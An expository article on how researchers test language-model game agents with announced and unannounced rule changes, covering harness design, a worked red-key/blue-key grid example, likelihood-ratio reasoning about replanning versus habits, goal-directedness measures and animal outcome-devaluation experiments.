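# Announced and unannounced rule changes in tests of language-model game agents

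## What a rule-change test is and what the agent can be told

A language-model agent is a language model that acts repeatedly in an environment, choosing each action based on the text or images it has received so far. Researchers often study such agents in games, because a game has a clear goal, a short list of moves and a score. In a rule-change test, they change how the game responds to the agent's moves but keep the stated goal, then check whether the agent still reaches it. They can describe the change to the agent beforehand, warn it that a change may come, or say nothing and let it find out by playing.

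### How a language model plays a game

A language model takes in text and produces text, and it keeps no memory from one call to the next. To play a game, it needs software around it, called a harness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the harness as the infrastructure that turns a stateless text-completer into an agent that remembers, uses tools and acts over many steps. In *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a harness for games that combined a single model with modules for perception, memory and reasoning.

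At each step, the harness writes a prompt describing the current position, the model replies with a move, and the harness passes the move to the game, whose response goes into the next prompt. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) prints the full prompt for such an agent. The fixed part explains the moves and their costs. The part that changes at every step contains the goal (collect three key fragments, then open the exit door), the patch of grid around the agent, a log of recent events, the agent's previous moves and the moves now available. The model must answer with one move and nothing else.

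Some harnesses let the agent write as well as read. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a set of multi-agent games, the model returns one action and at most one edit to its own notes. When a trial ends, it rewrites the notes as a short list of lessons. Only these lessons, summaries of earlier trials, and the evidence the agent has gathered about the game's rule carry over to the next trial.

The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed during play, so any change in the agent's behaviour comes from a change in the text it is given. Researchers call this in-context learning. The harness therefore largely determines what an agent can learn during play. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) found that without a harness, over three quarters of the models it tested often scored zero on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, or on the courtroom game Ace Attorney. Memory matters when a rule changes because, if the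 harness drops the line reporting a failed move, the next prompt shows no sign of the failure and the agent has no reason to try anything else.

### Why researchers change the rules

Winning an unchanged game is weak evidence about an agent's goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, put GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, in a grid where a locked door blocked the way to a goal square and a key opened the door. The agent reached the goal in all 100 runs. They then removed the door, leaving the key useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that were not on a shortest path, 75% went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress from its training data. If so, the perfect score in the first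 grid is harder to interpret, because the same association may partly explain why the agent fetched the key there.

A rule change distinguishes these possibilities. An agent that repeats its old moves after they stop working looks like it is following a stored routine, while one that finds a new route looks like it is pursuing the goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this intuition to define an agent as something that would switch to another policy (a way of choosing actions based on what it observes) if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

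In the worked example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right. Because of ice, it moves the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. Cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right therefore yields cheese with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the ice gets worse and *p* falls to 0.25 while *q* stays the same, these probabilities swap. A mouse that wants cheese should then switch to going left, but one that simply runs right will keep doing so.

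The mouse has to be aware that the ice is different, and most of the difficulty with rule-change tests comes from this condition. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before an agent settles on its policy, which it can take into account, from interventions made afterwards without its knowledge, which it cannot. An announced change is like the first kind, and a silent one is like the second, at least until the results of play begin to reveal it, just as the mouse could become aware of the different ice through repeated trials.

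Kenton and colleagues also consider a thermostat whose heater someone has rewired to cool the room. The thermostat keeps switching as before, so by their definition it is not an agent on its own. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a rewired heater. Kenton and colleagues put most trained reinforcement-learning policies in the same class as the thermostat, since these policies are frozen after training. A language-model agent doesn't fit neatly into that class. Its weights are also frozen, but the text it reads grows as the game is played, so its behaviour can change mid-game.

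### The red key and the blue key

The rest of the discussion uses one small example. An agent starts in the middle of the bottom row of a seven-by-seven grid. A red key lies three cells to its left, a blue key lies three cells to its right, and the exit is in the middle of the top row. The agent can carry one key at a time. The prompt gives the goal, "reach the exit", and includes the fact that the exit needs a key. The agent plays ten rounds from the same starting position, with the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. Each round allows enough moves to fetch the wrong key, find the exit shut and go back for the other. The red key opens the exit in rounds one to five, and only the blue key opens it from round six on.

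An earlier version of this example appears in *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for changing grid games while agents trained by reinforcement learning are playing them. A yellow key opens a door until, at a certain point, it stops working and a blue key is needed instead. The paper classes this as a "delta" change, in which the best solution is as long after the change as before. A "barrier" change makes the best solution longer (the door now needs two keys), and a "shortcut" change makes it shorter (the door needs none). After a shortcut, an agent can still get out by repeating its old moves, so its success doesn't show whether it noticed the change.

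Two details of the red-key game guard against similar accidents. The agent can carry only one key, so it can't pick up both and walk through without learning which one worked. The whole grid is visible because language models have been poor at navigating grids they can see only in part, and a run in which the agent gets lost shows little about how it handles keys. When Arghal and colleagues hid the cells that GPT-OSS-20B had not yet come near, it ran into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, still backtracked needlessly.

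What the agent reads at round six depends on the notice condition, meaning how much the experimenter tells it about the change.

| Notice condition | New text in the prompt | Text after the agent tries the red key |
|---|---|---|
| Full announcement | "The red key no longer opens the exit. The blue key does." | "The red key does not open the exit." |
| Announcement with the solution spelled out | The same, plus "Go right three cells, take the blue key, go back three and up six." | "The red key does not open the exit." |
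| Forewarning | "The rules of this game may change." | "The red key does not open the exit." |
| Silence with informative feedback | None | "The red key does not open the exit." |
| Silence with no feedback | None | "Round over." |

In the last row, the agent reads "Round over." whichever key it carried and whether or not the exit opened. It could reach the exit by luck or by a habit of swapping keys, but it could not find out that it had. This condition is hard to build cleanly in a game that the agent learns by playing, because the agent needs results in the early rounds, and their sudden absence is a small hint that something has changed.

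With only two keys, the top two rows of the table are nearly the same, because anyone who knows that the blue key works can see the route. In richer tasks they differ widely. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. This is not a game, but the same test design applies. One of the paper's changes makes a folder read-only when the usual solution writes a file there. The disclosed version of a task states the change but gives no guidance on how to adapt, so an agent that knows the folder is read-only must still think of restoring write access.

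A test can also give the agent more than a forewarning but less than an announcement. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka warn the agent in the prompt that "the environment can shift", and their log of recent events also records a shift when one occurs. The agent then knows that something has just changed but has to work out what.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar situation outside games, in which the agent isn't told about a rule change but gets informative feedback. The agent makes decisions in settings such as finance or healthcare, choosing one of four actions for each case, and a hidden rule determines how well each action scores. Partway through, the rule changes without notice: one of the factors that matter is replaced by another, and the effect of a second factor reverses. The agent knows the four families of rule that may apply, but not which one does or whether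 the rule will change. It sees its scores, and it can spend effort on test cases of its own design to see how every action would have scored. By default the harness deletes the finished cases and the agent's choices from later prompts and leaves only the scores. A falling score can therefore show the agent that something is wrong, but it has to run new tests to learn what.

When a rule change is unannounced, the agent's feedback can range from a message that names the failed key to a number that gradually falls. Two experiments can therefore both keep the change secret and still differ greatly in how much the agent can learn after one wrong move.

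### Changed rules, changed goals and hidden rules

Reinforcement learning describes a task by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function *P* gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, and the reward function *R* gives the payoff. A rule change can be described as a change to one or both of these functions. The dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that the standard theory assumes both stay the same over time, and it studies what happens when a large, unexpected change breaks that assumption. In the red-key game, the change is to *P*. Before round six, stepping to the exit with the red key opens it with probability 1, and afterwards with probability 0. For the blue key, these probabilities are reversed. *R* is the same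 in all ten rounds because the agent is rewarded only for reaching the exit.

A goal change alters *R*. At round six the prompt might instead read "From now on, stay away from the exit and stand in the top left corner." An agent that complies has followed a new instruction, so its compliance is little evidence of whether it was pursuing the exit in the first five rounds. (Psychologists do sometimes learn about goals by changing the value of the outcome itself, a method called outcome devaluation.) Balloch and colleagues also keep the agent's mission constant, but their reason is that they regard changes of goal and reward as close to continual and multitask learning, and they leave such changes to later work. Even in their toolkit, the distinction between rule changes and goal changes is not perfectly sharp. One of their changes moves the goal square. The instruction "reach the green square"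 still holds, so the definition used here counts this as a rule change, even though the rewarded location is new.

Singh and colleagues make the same distinction with a notation that suits language-model agents better, because it represents the instruction separately. A task is a triple (*I*, *E*, *G*) of the instruction, the environment, and the grader that decides whether the agent has succeeded. A silent rule change replaces only *E*, with *E*′. An announced change also adds a sentence to *I*. *G* stays the same in both cases. They accept a change only if the original solution fails in *E*′ and some adapted solution succeeds there, which rules out both irrelevant changes and impossible tasks.

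The adaptation gap is the agent's success rate on the original task minus its rate on the silently changed one. The disclosure gain is its success rate on the changed task with disclosure minus its rate without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gets out in 90% of games when nothing changes, in 50% when the change is silent and in 80% when the prompt announces it. The gap is 40 percentage points and the gain is 30, so announcing the change recovers three quarters of the drop.

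Other tests hide the rules from the start. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), agents receive a goal and a list of actions and must discover how a new game works by playing it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also withholds the goal, so the agent has to find out what counts as winning. In a hidden-rule version of the key game, the blue key would open the exit from round one. An agent that tried red, failed and then tried blue would have learned something about the game, but it would have had no winning routine from earlier rounds to give up. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) similarly separates earlier benchmarks that change goals or core mechanics from those whose goals and rules the agent must infer.

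In practice the two designs overlap, because a language model already has expectations from training. Some of the hidden rules in *Learn2Play Bench* deliberately contradict common game knowledge. In the tasks of Singh and colleagues, the agent starts fresh in the altered environment, so the change contradicts an assumption about how computers usually behave. Such an agent has a routine to abandon, but it learned that routine in training, where the experimenter did not see it form. The routine is easier to observe in the red-key game, because the prompt contains five rounds in which the agent itself fetched the red key.

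If the agent reaches the exit in round six after the prompt spelled out the route, it may simply have followed instructions. If the prompt said nothing, the agent could have worked out that the old key was useless and replanned, tried keys at random, or reproduced a puzzle from its training data. Its final position on the grid is the same in every case, so reaching the exit has to be interpreted separately for each of the five conditions.

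## What success and failure show under each kind of notice

At least four processes could get the agent through the exit in round six, when only the blue key works. They would lead to different behaviour depending on how much the experimenter discloses, so comparing results across notice conditions can rule some of them out.

### Four explanations of adapted behaviour

The agent may be replanning. It fetches a key because it expects that key to open the exit, and when the key fails it works out another way to the exit. It may instead be following the announcement, doing whatever the new text implies whether or not this leads to the exit. More simply, it may try something else after any failure and repeat anything that succeeded, a habit psychologists call win-stay, lose-shift. Finally, it may repeat whatever last worked. In round six it then fetches the red key, as it did before each of its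 five wins. Even this agent can look adapted if it happens to pick up the blue key once, because the blue key then becomes what last worked.

For each process, the table lists the keys the agent would fetch from round six on if that process acted alone and luck played no part.

| Notice condition | Replanning | Following the announcement | Switching after failure | Repeating what last worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
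| Full announcement | Blue at once | Blue at once | Red, then blue | Red in every round |
| Announcement with the solution spelled out | Blue at once | Blue at once | Red, then blue | Red in every round |
| Forewarning | Red, then blue, or an early check of both | Red in every round | Red, then blue | Red in every round |
| Silence with informative feedback | Red, then blue | Red in every round | Red, then blue | Red in every round |
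| Silence with no feedback | Red, or a guess | Red in every round | Red in every round | Red in every round |

After a full announcement, an agent that replans and an agent that follows the announcement should both choose the blue key. After a silent change with informative feedback, an agent that replans and an agent that switches after failure should both try the red key and then the blue one. Only replanning leads to the best available choice in both conditions, which is a reason to test the same agent in both. A silent change with no feedback hardly distinguishes the four strategies.

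The comparison is weakened because one agent can combine several processes. An agent that follows announcements and also switches after failure would behave nearly the same as a replanner in every row. The failure message also makes the processes harder to tell apart. With only two keys on the grid, "The red key does not open the exit" amounts to an instruction to fetch the blue one, so an agent that merely complies with text could act on it. With five keys, the same message would rule out only one, giving such an agent much less guidance.

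### How far one result moves the odds

An observer can use a likelihood ratio to judge whether an agent is a replanner or a text-follower, meaning an agent that only follows announcements. The ratio is how often a replanner would produce the observed result, divided by how often a text-follower would. Multiplying the observer's prior odds that the agent is a replanner by this ratio gives the new odds. The success rates below are invented to show the arithmetic.

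| Condition | Replanner succeeds | Text-follower succeeds | Ratio after a success | Ratio after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told of the change | 90% | 85% | 0.90 / 0.85 = 1.06 | 0.10 / 0.15 = 0.67 |
| Not told | 60% | 15% | 0.60 / 0.15 = 4.0 | 0.40 / 0.85 = 0.47 |

An observer who thinks an agent is 50% likely to replan should raise that estimate to about 51% if the agent succeeds after being told of the rule change, and to 80% if it succeeds without being told. If it fails without being told, the estimate should fall to 32%. This shift is smaller than the rise to 80% because replanners also fail the unannounced test 40% of the time.

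The natural logarithm of the ratio measures evidence in nats, which can be added across games. If the agent is a replanner, a told game gives on average 0.9 × ln 1.06 + 0.1 × ln 0.67, or about 0.011 nats in favour of replanning. An untold game gives about 0.53 nats, nearly fifty times as much. Adding the evidence assumes that the games are independent, which they are not if one misunderstanding causes the same failure every time.

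The 15% matters a great deal here, so experimenters should find out where it comes from. *ICLWorld* (2026), a test of how agents learn rules for computer and robot tasks, includes runs in which the rule is withheld altogether. Three models still succeeded on a few of the computer tasks, though on none of the robot tasks, and each time an ordinary guess happened to match the rule. In a Minesweeper task, one model took the first safe cell in reading order, which was the correct cell on all three boards. In another task, all three models merged conflicting records by keeping the newer value of each field, which was also the rule. Such successes don't show whether a model can adapt, and they raise the rate at which a text-follower passes a silent test.

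One remedy is to make lucky solutions nearly impossible. *EvoBelief* (2026), which studies agents that keep and test explicit rules about their world, includes two families of tasks that require one step a model would not expect from its training. The budget of 24 steps is too small to find that step by chance. The baseline agent scored near zero on these tasks but was competent in environments that mostly matched its expectations, so general weakness at the game does not explain the failure.

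But a tight budget also stops some replanners. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it cuts the text-follower's success rate from 15% to 1% and the replanner's from 60% to 30%. The ratio of the replanner's success rate to the text-follower's rises from 4 to 30, while the ratio of their failure rates moves from 0.47 to 0.71, closer to 1. Success on a hard silent test is therefore strong evidence of replanning, but failure is only weak evidence against it.

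The 4 to 1 ratio compares only replanning with following the announcement. If an agent with only a switching habit passes the silent test 55% of the time, success favours replanning over the habit by just 0.60 / 0.55, or 1.09 to 1. An observer who initially considered all three explanations equally likely would then assign 46% to replanning, 42% to the habit and 12% to following the announcement.

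### Habits that look like replanning

A habit can produce high scores after a silent change, though the clearest evidence comes from tool use, not games. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents scheduling requests and three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group could change without notice after turns 15, 40 and 65 of a 90-turn session. A failed tool returned only a failure signal. For each stretch after a possible change, Ye computed the share of tool calls that went to the working group, then multiplied the shares together. An agent that sends half its calls to the working group in each of two stretches scores 0.25.

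Ye then added an instruction to the prompt to reuse the tool that had just succeeded and to change to another group as soon as one failed. The instruction contained nothing about scheduling, why tools fail or what the user wants. The average score of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 0.38 to 0.74. Two weaker models barely improved, with MiMo-V2.5 going from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 0.25 to 0.32. In one session, after a change, DeepSeek tried the old group, then a second, then the third within a single turn, and used only the third from then on.

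GPT-5.5's jump in score overstates how much it learned to notice changes. Without the instruction, it already completed between 69% and 100% of turns, depending on the sequence of changes, because it usually called the working group along with others. Calling the extra groups lowered its score, and the instruction also told it not to mix groups. The experiment shows that a simple habit is enough for a high score, but not that an agent relies on one without being instructed to.

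Ye's data also distinguish two failures that look alike. DeepSeek had settled on the second group (at least 80% of its calls) before the next change in 12 of 16 sessions. In those sessions, whenever it missed the newly working group, it went back to the second one, which is consistent with repeating what last worked. MiMo had settled on the second group in only 2 of 16 sessions, so most of its later failures can't come from repeating that choice.

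A clearer failure message made little difference. GPT-5.5 scored 0.05 on one sequence of changes when failed tools were labelled temporarily unavailable, compared with 0.06 before, although only five sessions used the new message.

Near-optimal scores on a test with unannounced rule changes don't by themselves require a plan. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, a classic psychological test, the player matches cards by colour, shape or number and sees only "correct" or "incorrect", and the matching rule changes without notice. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), all the language models except DeepSeek made significantly more correct matches than the human participants and came close to an optimal strategy. The study describes how players adjust using three fitted quantities, none of which represents a plan: sensitivity to reward,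 sensitivity to punishment, and consistency of choice.

In a better design, inference and habit lead to different responses. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses four nonsense words, each with a correct response of left or right, and reverses all four responses together without announcement. An agent that adjusts word by word has to get each word wrong before correcting it, whereas one that has learned that the words reverse together can get one wrong and then answer the other three correctly when they next appear. The first appearances of those three words after a reversal therefore distinguish the two agents, and the study accordingly scores whole sessions for whether they show inference.

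### Why silence delays a replanner

An agent needs enough evidence to detect a silent change before it can respond to it. Detection is easy in the red-key game, because the red key never failed in the first five rounds, so a single failure is close to conclusive. It would be harder in a noisier game where the lock sometimes sticks, so that the red key fails in one round out of ten before the change and seven out of ten after it.

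A failure is then seven times as likely if the rules have changed, which is worth ln 7 = 1.95 nats of evidence for a change. A success is only a third as likely (0.3 against 0.9), which is worth 1.10 nats against it. Once the change has happened, a trial with the red key gives on average

0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.9) ≈ 1.03 nats.

An agent that initially considers a change 2% likely has odds of 1 to 49 and needs ln 49 = 3.89 nats of evidence to reach even odds. At 1.03 nats per trial, that takes about four trials. An agent that starts at 20% has odds of 1 to 4 and needs 1.39 nats, which takes one or two trials. A forewarning that doesn't identify the working key can still raise the starting probability from 2% to 20%, which would save between two and three trials.

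If the blue key mirrors the red one, failing seven times in ten before the change and once in ten after it, the agent should switch keys when it puts the chance of a change at 50%. An agent that initially puts that chance at 2% and sees one failure should raise its estimate only to 12.5% and fetch the red key again. Scoring this as a failure to adapt would penalise a correct calculation. Two failures in a row would raise the estimate to 50%, but a success between them would leave it at 25%.

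The same noise exposes the switching habit. An agent with that habit drops the red key at its first failure, on average 1.4 rounds after the change. This is sooner than the careful agent, so it will often score higher straight after the change. It does worse while the rule stays the same, because it also switches after every chance failure. With these rates it would spend an eighth of its rounds on the wrong key and fail in 17.5% of rounds, against 10% for an agent that kept the right key. A test that records only the rounds after a change would miss this difference and could rank the agent with the habit above the better reasoner.

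Wang and colleagues ran their decision tasks with and without the silent rule change to measure how much having to detect it lowers accuracy. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100, none of their eight models reached 70 with the change in place. Removing it raised the average by 6.2 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained up to 14.7 points, GPT-6 Sol hardly changed, and the weakest models gained less than one, apparently because they could not learn even a fixed rule. Keeping the change but leaving finished cases visible in the prompt raised the average by 9.4 points, so gathering evidence was at least as large an obstacle as the change itself.

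Wang and colleagues also asked the agents which factors mattered, once just before the change and once at the end, and scored how well the answers captured what had changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 64%, GPT-6 Sol 48% and GPT-6 Luna 10%. The four most accurate models ranked in the same order on this score as on accuracy. The number of test cases an agent ran predicted its accuracy much less well. DeepSeek ran 113 on average and reached an accuracy of 53, while Gemini ran 88 and reached 67. The differences between these models come from skill at choosing tests and recognising stale information, and an agent can lack these abilities however much it cares about the outcome.

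Even an agent built to test its own rules needs time to adapt to an unannounced change. In *EvoBelief*, the rule-testing agent and its comparison agent performed equally well in the first episodes after a silent switch. The rule-testing agent's lead was largest in the late episodes, after it had adopted the new rule.

### The case for announcing the change

These delays are a reason to prefer the announced test. Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent concerns only changes that the agent is aware of. Under this definition, if an agent hasn't noticed a rule change, continuing its old behaviour is not evidence against goal pursuit.

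Kenton and colleagues take their distinction between changes made before and after an agent settles on its policy from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). In a repeated game, they count a change that holds in every round as coming before, because the player can learn of it, and a change to one particular round, once learning has settled, as coming after. A silent change that lasts a single round therefore can't test adaptation. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the scheme so that each player bases its decisions on the changes it can see. This covers partial notice, such as telling the agent in its prompt that the red key no longer works but not that the blue one now does.

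The invented figure of 85% for the told text-follower assumed that the announcement nearly gives away the solution. If the announcement covers only the change, as with the read-only folder in the terminal tasks of Singh and colleagues, the agent still has to work out a new plan. Suppose that replanners manage this 75% of the time and text-followers 30%. Success multiplies the odds of replanning by 2.5, and failure multiplies them by 0.25 / 0.70 = 0.36, which is stronger evidence against replanning than a failure in the silent test (0.47). Reading the announcement is part of replanning here, so the two aren't rival explanations. If the same agent fails when the change is silent and succeeds when it is disclosed (a large disclosure gain), the likely obstacle was detection or exploration.

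Kenton and colleagues ask whether something matters to an agent for its own sake or only as a means, and an announced change can also test this. The mouse on the ice adjusts its choice when the ice becomes more slippery, because its position determines whether it gets the cheese. If the cheese no longer depended on its position, and the mouse knew this, it would stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

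The equivalent in the red-key game is an announcement that the blue key has replaced the red one and that the exit now stands open to everybody. An agent pursuing the exit should walk straight up six cells and ignore both keys. One that treats the news about keys as something to act on would still turn right. (Experimenters can go further and make the announcement false, which sets the text against the results of play.)

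In the closest result, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes picked up a useless key after Arghal and colleagues removed the door. They also built grids with two equally short routes to the goal, one of them passing a key that opened nothing. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without the key. The agent knew the rules and could see the whole grid, so it had no change to detect. The attraction to keys has little effect on success, but it is difficult to explain as a step towards the goal.

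### Separating goals from abilities

A weak agent may fail a silent test while doing its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure compares the agent's average result with two reference points:

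GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its capabilities − random result).

A score of 1 means the agent did as well as its capabilities allow, so an agent that often fails can still score 1. A score of 0 means it did no better than random choice. A score above 1 would show that the researchers had underestimated the agent's capabilities.

The difficult part is estimating what the agent would achieve by using its capabilities fully. Everitt and colleagues do this by splitting a task into parts and testing each part separately. In one task, the agent must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the agent can measure it as often as it likes, with random errors of around 10%. A separate test measures how accurately the agent can estimate one block's height. A simulation then adds errors of that size to the true heights,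 picks the two blocks that seem tallest and records the height of the tower. Choosing two blocks at random gives the lower reference point.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 and found that most were not fully goal-directed, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed far below the level predicted from its measured abilities. These models are now old, and the more lasting result is that a model can score very high on goal-directedness without always succeeding. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on a task that required planning and then building, on which no model was perfect.

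Applied to a silent rule change, the measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose that agent A notices the change in 80% of games, finds the new solution in 90% of the games where it notices, and carries it out correctly in 95% of those. Full use of these abilities would bring success in 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 68% of games. Agent B differs only in noticing the change half the time, which gives 43%. Random play succeeds in 10%. If A actually succeeds in 60% of games and B in 40%, A scores 0.50 / 0.58 = 0.86 and B scores 0.30 / 0.33 = 0.92. B wins less often and makes fuller use of what it can do. (The numbers are invented.)

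Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can see how the parts fit together and that a small part demands less goal-directedness than the whole. Both assumptions are harder to satisfy in a rule-change test. Testing detection on its own is also difficult, because asking an agent whether the rules have changed warns it that they might have. Wang and colleagues handled this by removing their questions and the agents' answers from the text that the agents saw later. The goal-directedness measure also covers only the goal in the prompt, and a model trained to finish quickly may take few measurements because it is pursuing that other aim.

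Arghal and colleagues kept difficulty constant instead of estimating ability. They had to, because difficulty alone greatly changed how the agent played. On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3% of GPT-OSS-20B's moves lay on a shortest route, against 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids. The share was 100% on open grids and 66.6% in the densest mazes. A rule change that also lengthened the route could therefore lower an agent's success even if the agent pursued its goal just as much.

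Arghal and colleagues took 300 grids and altered each in four ways: reflecting it, rotating it 90 degrees, swapping the start with the goal, and transposing it (exchanging rows for columns). Each alteration preserves the grid's size, the density of walls and the length of the shortest route. They found no significant difference in any measure; for success and accuracy, the smallest p-value was 0.18. This suggests that the agent was responding to the layout rather than to a preferred direction or corner. However, the alterations changed only the layout, not the rules. "Up" still moved the agent up, and the agent saw the new grid in full, so it had no old routine to give up and nothing hidden to discover. The red-key game uses the useful part of this design, since its change also leaves the best route equally long.

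Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model's bad moves came from bad information. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict the contents of each grid cell from the model's internal activations. The probe was right about 70% of the time. Its predictions form a decoded map, a rough picture of the grid as the model represents it. On average, this map placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions. An average of 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map, and 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

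That conclusion deserves some caution. Depending on grid size, 61% to 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, so the model may have had better information than the probe recovered. Arghal and colleagues got a closer match by counting a move as correct if it suited any of several likely positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions makes any move more likely to count.

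They also tried to change the model's moves by replacing some of its activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Replacing them at all layers, at the positions holding the grid or just before the answer, did change it, but that intervention is too broad to identify the particular belief behind a move.

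## Animal and human experiments on told and discovered changes

Psychologists were trying to distinguish habitual from goal-directed behavior before language models existed. Much of this work used rats, which can't be told about a change, so experimenters used outcome devaluation, which changes the value of a reward but not how the task works. Experimenters can also tell people about a change in words, and experiments on people suggest that an announcement makes them switch quickly but can make later changes harder to notice.

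### Outcome devaluation

The experimenter first trains an animal to do something for a reward, such as pressing a lever for food pellets. Then, with the lever out of reach, the experimenter makes the pellets worthless to the animal, usually by letting it eat some and then making it ill. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever and counts the presses without delivering any pellets.

If pellets did arrive, even an animal with nothing but a habit could learn to press less, because each press would bring a pellet it now dislikes. Without pellets, an animal can hold back from the start only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are no longer worth having. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, distinguish goal-directed actions, which stop once their outcome is worthless, from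 habitual actions, which continue because a cue that was present when the action was rewarded still triggers them.

Any animal presses less once the food stops, so the test needs a comparison group. In the original experiments, published by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson in 1981, rats earned one type of pellet by pressing and received another type regardless of what they did. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the earned pellet and others to the free one. Rats averse to the earned pellet pressed less than the others. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing for a devalued pellet, which suggested that repetition had turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

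The effect of longer training is harder to find in people. Schulz and Scheuber cite five failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues to produce habits in healthy people by training them far beyond what the task required. They also describe an experiment in which Gillan and colleagues told people that some outcomes were now worthless. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for those outcomes more often than healthy participants did. But the patients also knew less about which response produced which outcome, so their persistence could reflect poor knowledge of the task as easily as a strong habit.

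In the red-key game, a silent change with no feedback reveals almost nothing about the agent. Devaluation tests also withhold feedback, but they are informative because the animal has already learned about the change in the separate phase. This phase resembles a partial announcement, since the animal learns about the outcome but must still work out what to do.

### When the reward changes and when the route changes

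Devaluation changes the reward function *R*, while the rule change in the red-key game changes the transition function *P*. An agent may cope with one change but not the other, depending on what it has stored. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) compares three kinds of storage used in reinforcement learning. An agent can store only the total value of each action. It can store a model of what each step leads to and what each place is worth, and plan with it. Or it can store a successor representation, a running prediction of how often it will visit each place after a given starting point, and combine it with the current worth of those places.

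Suppose, in a variant of the key game, that the red key opens a room with a gold coin worth 10 points, and the blue key opens a room with a silver coin worth 4. The agent doesn't discount later rewards. With a successor representation, it computes the value of fetching the red key as 1 × 10 + 0 × 4 = 10 and of fetching the blue key as 0 × 10 + 1 × 4 = 4.

The experimenter puts the agent directly into the gold room, where it finds that the coin has become worthless. The red key's value falls to 1 × 0 + 0 × 4 = 0, so the agent should fetch the blue key. In a different experiment, the coins keep their values but the keys swap rooms. The agent finds this out by standing at the doors with each key in turn, without making the trip from the start. Its stored prediction for the trip still links the red key to the gold room, so it computes 10 for red and 4 for blue and fetches the wrong key.

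| What the agent has stored | Key it fetches after the gold coin becomes worthless | Key it fetches after the keys swap rooms |
|---|---|---|
| The total value of fetching each key | Red (wrong) | Red (wrong) |
| Where each key leads, and what each place is worth | Blue | Red (wrong) |
| A model of every step | Blue | Blue |

Reinforcement-learning researchers call these two tests reward revaluation and transition revaluation. An agent that passes a devaluation test may therefore still fail to handle a rule change, even if it values the outcome in both. Carvalho and colleagues explain that when a route is blocked or a place changes value, a model needs only a local correction, while stored totals need extensive relearning.

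Experimenters can also change what a rat's actions do, although they usually let it learn from the results. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, rats that had learned to press a lever for pellets could then also earn them by poking their noses into a hole, which produced pellets twice as often. Eight rats that had received only saline injections, the controls in a drug study, poked more as the session went on, but their lever pressing did not fall significantly. Because the rats kept receiving pellets, this test is more like a silent change with informative feedback than like devaluation.

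### Telling people that a threat has moved

Experimenters can announce a change to one group of human subjects and leave another to discover it. In *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, Atlas, Doll and colleagues (2016) showed people two pictures, one of which came with a mild electric shock on about a third of its appearances. The pictures swapped roles three times. The researchers told 30 participants at the start which picture came with shocks and announced every swap, while 38 others learned only from the shocks. They measured skin conductance, which rises when a person expects something unpleasant.

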